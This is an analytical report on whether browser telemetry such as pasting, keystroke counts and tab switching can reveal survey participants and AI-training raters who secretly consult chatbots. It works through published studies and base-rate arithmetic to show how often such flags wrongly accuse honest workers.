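These participants also differed from the rest in ways that did not follow from the flagging rules. They scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average person above about 93% of the others if scores follow a bell curve. They were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may point to people running several accounts through a proxy. Their answers to questionnaire items meant to measure the same thing were less consistent. Higher scores combined with careless questionnaire answers fit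 people who got outside help with the hard parts and clicked through the others.

According to the study's simulations, this much undetected cheating can shrink an experiment's measured effect by 10% and raise the number of participants it needs by up to 30%. Most of that increase comes from the smaller effect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. A 10% smaller effect alone calls for about 23% more participants.

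A keystroke shortfall is stronger evidence than a reader's sense that the prose sounds like ChatGPT, but it does not show who or what wrote the text. The researchers describe the 9% only as "consistent with AI assistance or other forms of outsourced responding". Pasting a paragraph from Wikipedia or an answer saved from an earlier study would produce the same shortfall.

The best available evidence on how often such a method would wrongly flag an honest person comes from people who answered a survey in front of a research assistant. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to samples from seven online platforms. Their typing test flagged unusually few keystrokes, typing that was too fast or too even, and pasting patterns that do not fit human behaviour. It allowed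 for autocomplete, which also fills in text that nobody typed.

The test flagged none of the 211. This is a good result, though it is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%. The rate would probably be higher among people working at home, because people sitting with a researcher have little chance to draft an answer in a word processor or paste from their notes, the habits most likely to cause a false flag. Zhang and colleagues designed their tests to catch AI agents, and they warn that the tests may miss people who only use an LLM to improve their own answers.

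### Following the text out and back

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to describe how text moves when a person consults a chatbot. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people to answer a survey about drones and privacy. The basic version took five minutes and mixed multiple-choice with open-ended questions. About 50 people took it on Prolific and about 50 on Mechanical Turk. A second Prolific group got a ten-minute version, a third was asked not to use AI, and a second Mechanical Turk group got a version that blocked copying and pasting. Excluding this last group, whose logs were not comparable, left 199 people.

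Of those 199, 30.7% copied or pasted at least once. Xu and Malkin did not consider that suspicious in itself and looked for narrower patterns.

The copy-and-paste rule flags a participant who copies text from the survey at least once and pastes text from outside it at least once. The text must be at least ten words long. Copying a question into a chatbot and pasting its answer back into the survey produces this pattern.

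A participant who gives the chatbot a screenshot copies nothing and would escape that rule. They still have to get the answer into the survey, so another rule flags anyone who pastes at least once for every open-ended question, which meant three pastes in the five-minute survey.

The script also recorded the text people pasted. One participant's pasted text contained the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a button that appears when a user selects part of ChatGPT's reply. The participant deleted those words before submitting. The survey ended by asking everyone whether they had used AI, and Xu and Malkin also counted a "yes" as a flag.

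No one on Prolific said yes when asked whether they had used AI. Of the 49 people on Mechanical Turk who could paste, 19 said yes, but the paste rules had already flagged 17 of them, so the question added two people. At least 22 of the flagged workers on Mechanical Turk denied using AI. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of those who said yes were answering at random, in which case the question would be a better test of inattention than of honesty.

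### How far to trust the rules

Xu and Malkin wrote these rules after reviewing every response and its log by hand, then applied them to the same participants. They report that the rules and self-reports together caught every response they had suspected from the review, which is expected because they based the rules on that review. They acknowledge that they had no independent record of who used an LLM. The right test would apply rules fixed in advance to new participants whose LLM use is known.

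They had come close to running one in the spring of 2025, when they randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use an LLM or not, intending to train a detector on the results. But they concluded that students in a room do not behave like workers at home. The students did not browse other websites during the survey, for example, and some pasted in several paragraphs from the chatbot without shortening them. So the only data with ground truth about LLM use came from students who were unusually easy to detect.

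What people wrote gives the flags some support. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, with Alan Turing named six times and Leonardo da Vinci five. Only one of the 153 other participants chose a scientist. This difference is hard to explain without chatbot use. Two people who judged the responses by reading them mostly agreed with the rules, though they thought 11 flagged participants were genuine and suspected six the rules had not flagged.

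Other differences between the groups are harder to interpret because 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 unflagged ones were on Prolific. Comparing suspected LLM users with the rest therefore largely means comparing Mechanical Turk with Prolific. The flagged participants wrote longer answers, with a median of 31 words against 12, and did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67% correct against 91%. Mechanical Turk had a reputation for careless work long before ChatGPT, so the lower comprehension score may reflect the platform rather than LLM use.

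The comprehension result is odd if these participants were using an LLM for everything, since all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered the question correctly. They suggest that some participants used an LLM for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much thought. This would be a problem for a developer, who would receive polished rationales for ratings that neither a person nor an LLM had carefully considered.

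Flagged participants took a median of 607 seconds over the survey, against 372 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. This also counts against the popular belief that LLM users finish early. In the summarising task, however, people who admitted using an LLM had been about 22% faster. An LLM probably saves more time on a long summary than on a short opinion. Tab switching alone was also a poor signal, with many misses and many false alarms.

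### The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk

The rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with the same survey and entry requirements on both. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance.

Some of this activity may have come from people working together, or from one person with several accounts, rather than from individual workers opening ChatGPT. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did.

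Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide in 2026. Their typing test flagged 1.5% of 200 people on Prolific and 37% of 100 people recruited from Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch, with the other platforms in between. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, so its results may soon be mainly of historical interest.

The Prolific figures fall from about 35% in 2023 to 9%, 8% and 1.5% since, but the studies differ too much to show that LLM use has collapsed. The 2023 figure comes from a text classifier and a task that invites LLM use. The later ones come from logs, surveys and different rules, and some of those studies discouraged AI use.

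The gap matters for monitoring raters because precision depends on the base rate. Suppose that Xu and Malkin's rules wrongly flag 3% of honest people (an invented figure). About a third of the flagged participants on Prolific would then be innocent, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on Mechanical Turk. A developer who recruits experts through an agency may not know which pool theirs resembles.

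### Innocent reasons to paste

Each rule excludes some honest behaviour and allows other honest behaviour. The table applies the definitions to five things an honest worker might do. "Keystroke comparison" means checking by hand whether the recorded typing can account for the answer.

| Behaviour | Any copy or paste | Copy-and-paste rule | One paste per question | Keystroke comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
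| Copies a term to look it up | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Moves a sentence within an answer | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged if done in every answer | Not flagged |
| Corrects an answer in a grammar checker and pastes it back | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged if done in every answer | Probably not flagged |
| Drafts answers in a word processor | Flagged | Flagged if the worker also copied survey text | Flagged if done for every answer | Flagged |
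| Translates the question, then translates the answer back | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged if done for every answer | Flagged |

The copy-and-paste rule has a ten-word minimum, so it doesn't flag small edits. It also requires the copied text to come from the survey, which protects people who send their own writing to a grammar checker, and the pasted text to come from outside, which protects people who quote the question. But breaking any one rule is enough to be flagged. Someone who runs every answer through a grammar checker passes the copy-and-paste rule but is still flagged by the one-paste-per-question rule.

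Drafting in a word processor is the most troublesome case because it can leave the same log as using a chatbot. Xu and Malkin think this is uncommon, since browsers now check spelling in text boxes, and suggest telling participants not to do it. That seems reasonable for a five-minute survey, but it is less convincing for an expert who writes long rationales for hours at a time and has already lost one when a page timed out.

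Another difficulty with translation is that the translation tool may itself be an LLM, and researchers can't tell from the log whether the worker used it for anything more. People who dictate their answers may also show fewer keystrokes than their text would need if typed, depending on how the software enters it.

The rules also miss any worker who reads a chatbot's answer and retypes it. Xu and Malkin doubt that anyone would bother, since retyping takes as long as filling in the survey oneself. But using a chatbot spares the worker the thinking, which is most of the effort when comparing two long responses, and a one-sentence rationale takes only seconds to retype.

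### Prolific's own check

Prolific has offered researchers a ready-made check of this kind since May 2025. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes an "LLM authenticity check" that examines more than 15 behaviours, such as copying, pasting and tab switching, while a participant answers a free-text question. The check does not analyse the wording of the answer. In Prolific's own tests, it had a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. *Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) repeats both figures and adds that the check works only on free text.

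These numbers are much better than any in the academic studies. They may well be accurate, but they are Prolific's figures for its own product, and neither article describes the test behind them, including who took part and how Prolific knew which participants had used an LLM. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has objected to Prolific's claims for a companion check that looks for bots. He pointed out that outside researchers cannot verify those claims because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

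The missing number is recall. Gordon gives it for the bot check but not for the LLM check, and Haycraft Mee does not give it either. The two published figures do limit what it can be. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

recall = false-positive rate × precision / (1 − precision) × (1 − base rate) / base rate,

which with Prolific's figures comes to about 0.46 × (1 − base rate) / base rate. If half of the people in the test used an LLM, the check caught about 46% of them. If a third did, it caught about 91%. The share cannot have been much below 31%, because recall would then exceed 100%. So the check may catch nearly everyone, or it may miss more than half, and a customer cannot tell which.

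Prolific's statement that a flag is correct 98.7% of the time is based on a test in which at least three people in ten used an LLM. By the same calculation, a customer should expect lower precision if fewer people in the pool use one. If 9% do, precision falls to between 88% and 94%, depending on which of the two recall figures is right. If 2% do, it falls to between 61% and 76%, so a flag would still be more likely right than wrong.

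Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises against using the check in studies that need only very short answers, because inauthentic behaviour is harder to detect in them, and in studies where participants have to research or refer to outside sources. It also recommends putting one question on each page, so that the behaviour can be tied to an answer. The check is nonetheless on by default for every study in AI Task Builder, one of the tools it supports. An older Prolific help page states that the check looks for any outside source, including ordinary websites, and tells researchers to read a flagged answer and consider the participant's explanation before rejecting the answer.

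Raters submit far more often than survey participants, so even a small error rate adds up. Prolific tells participants that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions. If errors were independent, an honest person who made 100 submissions would have about a 45% chance of at least one false flag. The errors are probably not independent, because habits such as drafting in a word processor persist across tasks. Most honest raters would then never be flagged, but a few would be flagged repeatedly, and to the developer they would look much like cheaters.

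## The case that focus loss looks the same as ordinary browsing

A script in a web page can reliably detect that someone has left, but not why. People leave pages all day to read email, look up a word or change the music. If honest raters do so nearly as often as raters who consult a chatbot, a developer can learn little from focus losses. Xu and Malkin's survey is the most direct test of this, because they scored tab switching on its own and also looked at copying and pasting.

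### A tab-switching rule tried on 199 people

Xu and Malkin counted how often each participant switched away from the survey and flagged anyone who did so at least as many times as the survey had open-ended questions. Someone who gets every written answer from a chatbot would normally leave the survey at least once per question. Xu and Malkin compared the flagged participants with the 46, out of 199, whom they already suspected of using an LLM.

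The rule agreed with their suspicions for 79.9% of participants, an accuracy they call surprisingly high. But its F1 score was only .545. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of suspected users the rule flagged, FP is the number of other participants it flagged, and FN is the number of suspected users it missed.

Xu and Malkin don't give these counts, but the two scores determine them. An accuracy of 79.9% means the rule was right about 159 people and wrong about 40, so FP + FN = 40. With an F1 of .545, the only whole number that fits for TP is 24. The other counts follow by subtraction.

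| | Suspected of LLM use | Not suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for tab switching | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 135 | 157 |
| Total | 46 | 153 | 199 |

Precision is 24 out of 42 (57%), recall is 24 out of 46 (52%), and the false-positive rate is 18 out of 153 (about 12%). The accuracy looks good mainly because most participants were not under suspicion. A rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 153 people (76.9%), six fewer than counting tab switches.

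The participants' platform predicts suspected LLM use better than their tab switching does. Of the 46 suspects, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, where only eight participants were not suspected. Flagging everyone on Mechanical Turk and no one on Prolific, without using the logs, would have given an accuracy of 93.5% and an F1 of .86. Some of the apparent link between tab switching and LLM use may therefore be a difference between platforms. Mechanical Turk workers might switch tabs more often for other reasons, such as looking for their next task.

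At least two-thirds of the rule's flags on Prolific were wrong by Xu and Malkin's standard. At most eight of the 18 false positives can have come from Mechanical Turk, so at least ten came from Prolific. Prolific had only five suspects, so at most five flags there were correct.

That standard is doubtful, because nobody knows which participants used an LLM. Of the 46 listed as LLM users, 44 were included because they copied and pasted, and the other two admitted using AI. As Xu and Malkin point out, pasting text from outside the survey normally requires leaving it, so most people on the list had to switch tabs. Anyone who used an LLM on a phone is missing from the list, and the rule would have missed them too, so its recall among all LLM users could easily be below 52%. But some of the 18 "false positives" may have read a chatbot's answer in another tab and retyped it, which would mean the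 rule correctly flagged LLM users whom the list had left out.

Tab switching still carries some information. The test statistic that Xu and Malkin report implies that a randomly chosen suspect would have switched more often than a randomly chosen non-suspect about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a real difference between groups, but it is far too weak to count as evidence against one person.

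### What a flag is worth when few people use AI

A developer who has flagged a rater needs to know how likely it is that this rater used AI. That probability is the flag's precision, and the earlier formula for it is a form of Bayes' rule:

P(AI | flag) = P(flag | AI) × P(AI) / P(flag).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(flag | AI) is recall. P(AI) is the base rate, and P(flag) is the share of all raters the system flags, rightly or wrongly.

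Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants in their basic survey on Prolific of using AI. If the same share of 1,000 raters used AI, the tab-switching rule, at its recall and false-positive rate, would flag about 42 of the 80 who did and about 108 of the 920 who did not. Only 42 of the 150 flagged raters, or 28%, would have used AI. If the false-positive rate on Prolific was about 7%, the lowest the counts allow, that share would rise to 40%.

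The same rule has a form that is easier to use in one's head. The likelihood ratio of a flag is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, which for tab switching is 52.2 / 11.8, or about 4.4. A person who used AI is 4.4 times as likely to be flagged as one who did not. Then

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

At a base rate of 8%, the odds that a rater used AI are 80 to 920, or 0.087. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4.4 gives 0.39, which is again a probability of 28%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so the flag would give no information about whether a rater used AI.

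A flag is more likely right than wrong only if its likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against AI use. With a ratio of 4.4, this requires a base rate above about 18%. The table compares tab switching with a much better flag, which has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a recall of 90%, giving a likelihood ratio of 150. The false-positive rate is Prolific's published figure for its LLM check. The recall is an assumption because Prolific has not published one.

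| Base rate | Precision of tab switching alone | Precision of the better flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 75% |
| 5% | 19% | 89% |
| 8% | 28% | 93% |
| 20% | 53% | 97% |
| 50% | 82% | 99% |

At a 2% base rate, tab switching wrongly flags about 33 people for every three LLM users it catches, and even the better flag wrongly flags one. The published figures for Prolific's check don't come from focus loss alone. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* lists home-made screen-focus checks among the techniques that don't work, calling them "noisy" on their own because they wrongly flag people such as those working from notes.

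Base rates vary enough between pools to greatly change how often a flag is right. Retraction Watch describes a study funded by Prolific that used Prolific's detection tool. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies appeared to contain text no human had written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. If those shares are roughly right, and tab switching worked as it did for Xu and Malkin, a tab-switching flag would be right less than 5% of the time at the 12 companies and about 46% of the time at the thirteenth.

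A rater may complete hundreds of tasks, but repeated flags from the same rater are not independent evidence. A rater who keeps a dictionary open in another tab will leave the page on every task for the same innocent reason, so the tenth flag adds very little to the first. A developer who treated ten flags as independent would multiply their likelihood ratios and raise the odds almost three millionfold. Focus loss and pasting overlap in a similar way. Anyone who pastes from another page has already left the task page, so a developer who multiplies the two ratios counts one trip twice.

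### Where people go when they leave

Finding out what a focus loss means requires recording where people went. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, using a German panel whose members had agreed to let software record their browsing on their registered computers and phones. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, 685 of them answered surveys that tested their knowledge of politics and recent events. The researchers used the time of each survey to find the web addresses visited during it, searched for suspicious ones and checked those by hand.

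Munzert and colleagues found that 66% of respondents visited other websites during at least one survey, but only 35% of those people had looked up an answer. Most of the other traffic went to search engines, video streaming, social media, email and online shopping. They warn that methods that treat switching screens as a sign of cheating may produce many false positives.

About 23% of all respondents looked up an answer, so 77% did not, and 43% of all respondents left for some other reason. A rule that flagged any visit to another site would therefore have flagged more than half of the honest respondents (43 out of 77, or 56%). Everyone who looked up an answer online visited another site, so the likelihood ratio is 100 / 56, or about 1.8. These figures cover up to four surveys per person, so fewer honest people would have left during any single survey. The figures also leave out anyone who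 looked up answers on a device without the software.

Munzert and colleagues ran a similar survey in the United States, where respondents first had to promise not to look anything up. Of the 409 people whose full browsing they could see, four cheated. In a wider sample of 963, where they could often see only the site and not the exact page, 61% still visited other websites during the survey. The promise was not randomly assigned, so it may not explain the low rate of cheating. But if such promises do work, they make focus loss weaker evidence of cheating, because they prevent cheating without stopping people from checking email or shopping. If 1% of people cheat and 61% leave the survey page, fewer than one in fifty of those who leave would be cheating.

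Perhaps the length of an absence can separate LLM use from ordinary browsing. In the German survey, the median time on a question was over a minute longer when respondents looked up the answer. But a model that combined response time with information about the respondent and the question had only 60% precision and 60% recall.

The absences that Wilcox and Pollock recorded in physics tests were mostly short. Focus loss was the most common event in their logs, and the median absence lasted 21 seconds in introductory courses and 34 seconds in upper-division ones. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of absences lasted less than a minute, and fewer than a tenth lasted more than five. Wilcox and Pollock compare this to the time a student might spend "spacing out" during a test in class. Half a minute is also about how long it takes to paste a question into a chatbot and read a short answer, so a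 cutoff low enough to catch that would also flag most students whose attention had only wandered.

Another way to distinguish looking up answers from ordinary browsing is to check whether people leave more often on particular questions. Wilcox and Pollock describe an earlier study by Bonham of an online astronomy test, in which students' window switches appeared random, with no clustering on particular questions. Scores don't clearly distinguish the two behaviors either. In the physics data, students who had left the tab scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than their classmates in introductory courses and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in upper-division courses, though the upper-division difference was not statistically significant.

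Focus loss is a better signal of cheating in exams that forbid students to leave the page, because the rule lowers the false-positive rate. In Akçapınar's programming exam, nearly half of the class never triggered a flag, probably because students who meant to follow the rules stayed on the page. Raters working at home have no such rule, so they are more like Munzert's survey respondents.

### When the log includes the address

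Some exam software can record which sites a student visits. *When Chatting Isn't Cheating*, by Joyner, Beda and colleagues, uses such records from two online graduate computer science courses at Georgia Tech. Students could use anything on the internet during their exams, including ChatGPT, but not consult other people.

Because every student was free to browse during the exams, focus loss alone would have been useless for detecting AI use. On one two-hour exam in summer 2023, the average student opened about 32 different addresses. More than half of the visits went to the site that hosted the course's lectures and discussion forum, and about a quarter went to Google. Depending on the exam, between 6% and 34% of students were recorded opening a site that the researchers classed as AI. When everyone leaves the page, a focus-loss flag has 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate, so its likelihood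 ratio is 1.

The addresses let Joyner and colleagues distinguish a chatbot from a search engine, a course page or Google Translate, which some students seem to have needed to understand the questions. An ordinary annotation page can't distinguish between any of these. But when the researchers watched screen recordings of 20 sessions that the records had marked as AI use, they found that in six of them the student had not used AI. Three students had gone to Semantic Scholar, which has AI features, just to open a paper from the reading list. The other three had ChatGPT open in the background and never used it.

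The precision was 70% (14 of 20 sessions), though with so few sessions the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Among those 14, one student typed a question into ChatGPT and never went back to read the reply. Eight used ChatGPT throughout the exam, and five of them mostly trusted its answers. Others asked for little more than the definition of a term. A list of addresses does not distinguish these kinds of conduct, which are very different to a developer.

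If a record of the sites someone visited is wrong about three times in ten, a record showing only that they left the page will be wrong more often. Recording the sites also required proctoring software that filmed the student and the screen.

### Raters who have good reason to leave

For some rating work, leaving the page is part of doing the job well. Suppose two responses give different dates for the same treaty and the rater has to choose the more accurate one. A careful rater copies the treaty's name, opens an encyclopedia in another tab, reads for half a minute, comes back and clicks. A rater who asks a chatbot instead produces the same sequence of events. Copying and then leaving was much more informative than focus loss alone in the physics tests, but it would not distinguish these two raters.

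The clearest example of such a requirement is in the fact-checking tasks that Soprano studied, where workers may have to give a web address as evidence. A worker who gave an address without searching would look more suspicious than one who searched.

Guidelines for raters and writers of training data also set goals that are hard to meet from memory. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training, asks for "helpful, accurate, and safe responses" in its *Example RLHF guidelines*, a set of sample instructions for collecting preference data. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, warns people who write an AI assistant's replies against unfounded assumptions and incomplete information. It also forbids them from copying text from other sources, including ChatGPT, without editing it. A contributor could read several websites and write a reply in their own words without breaking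 this rule, but the log would still show several departures.

Prolific advises against using its LLM check on tasks that need outside research, such as summarising a Wikipedia article, because the check falsely flags legitimate copying and tab switching.

When raters need to check facts, focus loss can even be evidence against LLM use. Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that 80% of honest raters leave the page to check a fact, while only 60% of those who use an LLM leave, because the rest use a phone. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so if 8% of all raters use an LLM, only about 6% of those who leave the page do. A developer who withheld pay for focus losses would mostly punish people who checked their facts, and those people could most easily avoid the penalty by no longer checking.

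### How search compares with AI

*Clicks Don't Lie*, a study by Appen data scientists Arjun Patel and Phoebe Liu, compares the logs of people using a search engine with those of people using an AI tool. Appen supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. The same crowdworkers completed tasks in American English under three conditions: no outside help, access to a search engine, and access to generative AI. They also recorded their screens. Appen summarises the study in an article.

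The median proportion of key presses was much lower when people had AI (0.374) than when they worked alone (0.918). With AI, they also deleted less and moved the mouse outside the application window more, with a median off-screen proportion of 0.238. Xu and Malkin had suspected that mouse movements towards a chatbot's window might be detectable in this way, though they did not analyse them. The number of mouse clicks in their survey was almost the same for suspects and everyone else.

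For fact-checking, the comparison that matters is between search and AI, and that difference seems to have been much smaller than the one between unaided writing and AI. According to Appen, workers who could search made only "a tad more" key presses and deletions than those with AI, and fewer than those working alone. Answers written with search and with AI both tended to contain lists or bullet points. Appen presents the study as promising for detecting AI, and it is promising for telling AI use from unaided writing. But a developer whose honest raters search the web needs to tell AI use from search, and the article gives no figures for the search condition. It also omits the number of workers and how often a rule based on these measures would be wrong.

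Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, so a rater who meant only to search the web may get an LLM's answer without opening a chatbot.

### Putting a search engine inside the page

A developer could reply that raters leave the annotation page to look things up only because it has no search tool. If it had one, honest raters would have less reason to leave, and raters who still left would stand out more.

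A search tool would make focus loss better evidence of AI use if it kept more honest raters on the page. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of honest raters and 90% of LLM users leave the page when there is no search tool. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so at a base rate of 8%, about 12% of the raters who leave are using an LLM. If the tool cut departures among honest raters to 15% and didn't change those among LLM users, the ratio would rise to 6 and the share to 34%. About two out of three flagged raters would still be innocent.

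Crowd_Frame includes its own search engine and logs the worker's queries and the results. A developer can therefore see whether a worker searched for a claim before judging it, which is direct evidence of checking and may be more useful than any record of the worker leaving the page. A developer can also choose a search service without AI summaries. However, a worker could still run one search for show and then ask a chatbot.

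The search tool would reduce departures by an uncertain amount. Raters have to open a website to read a search result, and if it opens in a new tab, the annotation page loses focus even though they used the approved tool. The developer would have to match each of these departures to a click on a result and discount it. Some raters will still leave to use their usual search engine or check email, and others will need a translator, a calculator or a specialist database.

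One experiment suggests that people still leave the page even when it contains the AI tool they are assumed to be leaving for. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes two writing studies on Prolific in which some participants had an AI tool inside the page and others had to write alone. The page ran in full-screen mode and showed a warning with a running count of violations to anyone who left it or switched windows. Anyone the software removed could not restart under the same participant ID.

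If people broke these rules mainly to reach a chatbot, removals should have been more common among those writing alone. Across the two studies, the group counts show 32 removals among people writing alone and 35 among people who had the AI tool. (The first study's group counts add up to 32, although the paper gives the total as 29.) This is only weak evidence that most departures had other causes, because the software also warned participants after 30 seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, so the removals may include people who stopped to think. Some people with the built-in tool may also have wanted a different chatbot. A developer could get a clearer answer by giving a search tool to only half of the raters and comparing how often each half leaves the page.

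## Whether the signals carry over from written answers to clicked ratings

In the studies of crowd work, the best evidence of LLM use came from pasted text and missing keystrokes. Neither signal helps when a rater only clicks "Response B", because the task involves no pasting or typing. The browser records the same click whether the rater weighed both responses for five minutes or got the answer from a chatbot without reading either. If telemetry can expose covert LLM use in preference labelling, it will have to rely on weaker signals, mostly signs that text has left the page.

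### Copying out without pasting in

Someone who uses a chatbot to answer a written survey question usually transfers the question to the chatbot and the answer back to the survey. Xu and Malkin's copy-and-paste rule checked for both transfers. With a preference label, the rater still has to get the item to the chatbot, but the answer is a single letter, which the rater can remember.

A rater who clicks a rating doesn't need to paste an LLM's answer into the page, so the developer has no pasted text to examine. In written answers, that text can contain traces of LLM use, such as the stray "Ask ChatGPT" that Xu and Malkin found. A copy event on the annotation page contains only text that the developer put there, so it can show which part of the item interested the rater but not where the text went.

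Raters can also easily avoid copying the task text by taking a screenshot. In a written survey, Xu and Malkin could still catch these raters by counting pastes, but raters don't paste anything when they click their answers.

Prolific limits its LLM check to free-text answers, so it can't help with tasks that collect only clicked preferences. Prolific's separate bot check covers all question types, but it is meant to detect automation rather than a person who clicks the answer a chatbot recommended.

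### One comparison, four raters

Suppose an annotation page shows a 40-word question about storing and reheating cooked rice, followed by two 200-word responses that disagree about how many days the rice will keep. The rater has to pick the better response and give the reason in a text box underneath.

The table shows what four raters who all choose Response B would probably leave in the log before reaching the rationale box. These predictions are based on how browsers record events, and nobody has tested them.

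| Rater | Text copied from the page | Focus loss | Activity on the page | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and decides | None | None | A minute or more of reading | One click |
| Checks the storage time with a search engine | None or a few words | One or more | A minute or more of reading, before or after the search | One click |
| Copies the item into a chatbot and clicks its verdict | About 440 words, in one to three copies | One to three | Possibly only a few seconds | One click |
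| Photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on a phone | None | None | The page stays open while the rater waits | One click |

A rater who asks an LLM on a phone leaves almost the same log as one who decides alone. Neither copies anything or leaves the page. The phone user might scroll less, but if both responses fit on the screen, an honest rater doesn't need to scroll either.

A rater who checks a fact and a rater who copies the item into a chatbot both leave the page, so counting focus losses would not separate them. They differ in how much text they copy and perhaps in how long they spend reading. But if the chatbot user takes a screenshot instead of copying the text, the log could match that of a fact-checker who typed the search by hand.

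Real raters will not keep to these four types. Someone might read both responses carefully, choose A, ask a chatbot for a second opinion and switch to B. Crowd_Frame would record the absence and the changed answer, which would look suspicious, but a rater who left to check a fact and then corrected a wrong answer would produce the same record.

### What a rationale box adds

If raters must write a rationale, the paste and keystroke signals are available again. A chatbot user who copies the 440-word item and pastes in a 50-word explanation produces the two-way pattern from the survey studies. A fact-checker might paste a quotation or a link, but would probably type the rest.

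These signals help show who wrote the reason, but the developer mainly wants to know who chose the label. A rater who got the label from a chatbot can click B and type "B gives the safer storage time". The log will contain at least 30 key presses for those 30 characters, because the rater did type them. A rater who compared the responses alone, but asked a chatbot to put the reason into better English and pasted the result, will be flagged. A developer who discarded labels with pasted reasons would therefore lose the second rater's own judgment while keeping the label that the chatbot chose for the first.

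It is not known which mismatch is more common. Xu and Malkin suspected that some of their participants used an LLM for the written answers and clicked through everything else. But comparing two long responses takes much more effort than answering most multiple-choice survey questions, so raters have more reason than survey participants to let an LLM choose for them.

If the rationale is optional, a chatbot user can leave the box empty. An honest rater in a hurry can do the same, so an empty box is poor evidence of chatbot use. If there is no box, the developer has only the events in the table.

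A developer could also require a written rationale on randomly selected tasks and show the text box only after the rater has chosen a response. A rater who had read neither response would then have to read them or return to the chatbot. If the rater left the page again at that point, it would tell the developer more than the first departure did. This would still need testing, because honest raters might also leave again to look something up.

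Rationales may also make rating decisions more transparent and their quality easier to enforce. With those aims, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked people rating the relevance of web pages to support each rating with a specific form of rationale. They analysed the costs and benefits over more than 10,000 judgments. They did this work before ChatGPT, when a sensible reason was better evidence that a person had thought about the item.

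### Copied length, time away and reading time

The length of the copied text looks like the most useful of the signals that still work when raters don't write a rationale. A rater who is checking a fact only needs to copy a name or a phrase, but one who asks a chatbot to compare the responses needs to copy most of the item. A rule that flagged anyone who copied more than half of the item would therefore not flag most fact-checkers. Crowd_Frame does not store what a worker copies, but a developer could usually recover the length from its log of selected text.

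Raters sometimes have good reasons to copy a whole response, such as to count its words, translate it or run its code. On coding tasks, running the code may be the most careful thing a rater can do. Copying the prompt and both responses is more suspicious than copying one response, because someone who only wants to run the code doesn't need the prompt. A rater who uses a chatbot and learns of a check for this could evade it by copying smaller pieces or taking a screenshot.

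Time away from the page is a less promising signal, even when adjusted for the length of the item. A chatbot can compare two long responses nearly as fast as two short ones, so a rater who uses one need not be away longer for a longer item. The same is true of a rater who leaves to look up a date. For both, the length of the absence probably depends more on what they are asking than on how much text is on the page.

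Time spent on the page should be more sensitive to length, because a person who reads the item needs longer when there is more of it. At 400 words a minute, the fast reading speed that Veselovsky and colleagues assumed, the rice item takes 66 seconds and a 1,600-word item takes four minutes. A developer could fit a line to each rater's tasks:

time on page = a + b × number of words.

Here a is the time the rater takes regardless of length, and b is the extra time per word. A rater who read everything at 400 words a minute would have a b of 0.15 seconds, while one who copied every item into a chatbot and clicked the verdict would have a b near zero. Several hundred completed tasks are enough to estimate a rater's b fairly well. A small a does not count against naturally quick readers.

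A b near zero suggests that the rater isn't reading the items on the page, but it doesn't show what they are doing instead. They may be clicking at random, or copying each item into a word processor to read it in larger type. An expert may also notice a fatal error in the first line and stop reading.

Comparisons with known answers could help distinguish some raters who use an LLM from those who click at random. With two options, someone clicking at random would be right about half the time, while someone using a capable LLM should do much better. A rater who spends almost no time on the items and still gets them right is therefore more suspicious than one who is just as fast but gets many wrong. The accurate rater could also be an expert who reads only the first line.

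Scrolling and mouse movement are also weak signals because raters can learn to produce them. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes working for an AI-training site that made him install software to track his time and score his productivity. The software counted mouse movement as work, and he risked losing access to tasks if his score fell below 65%. He got into the habit of slowly moving his mouse around the desk while he read, and he stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos.

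This is one person's account, and most of his work was matching images and writing prompts. But comparing two responses carefully involves a lot of sitting still. A vendor that scored raters this way would teach honest ones to fake movement and drive some of them away from the tasks that most depend on reading.

### Behaviour and the quality of clicked work

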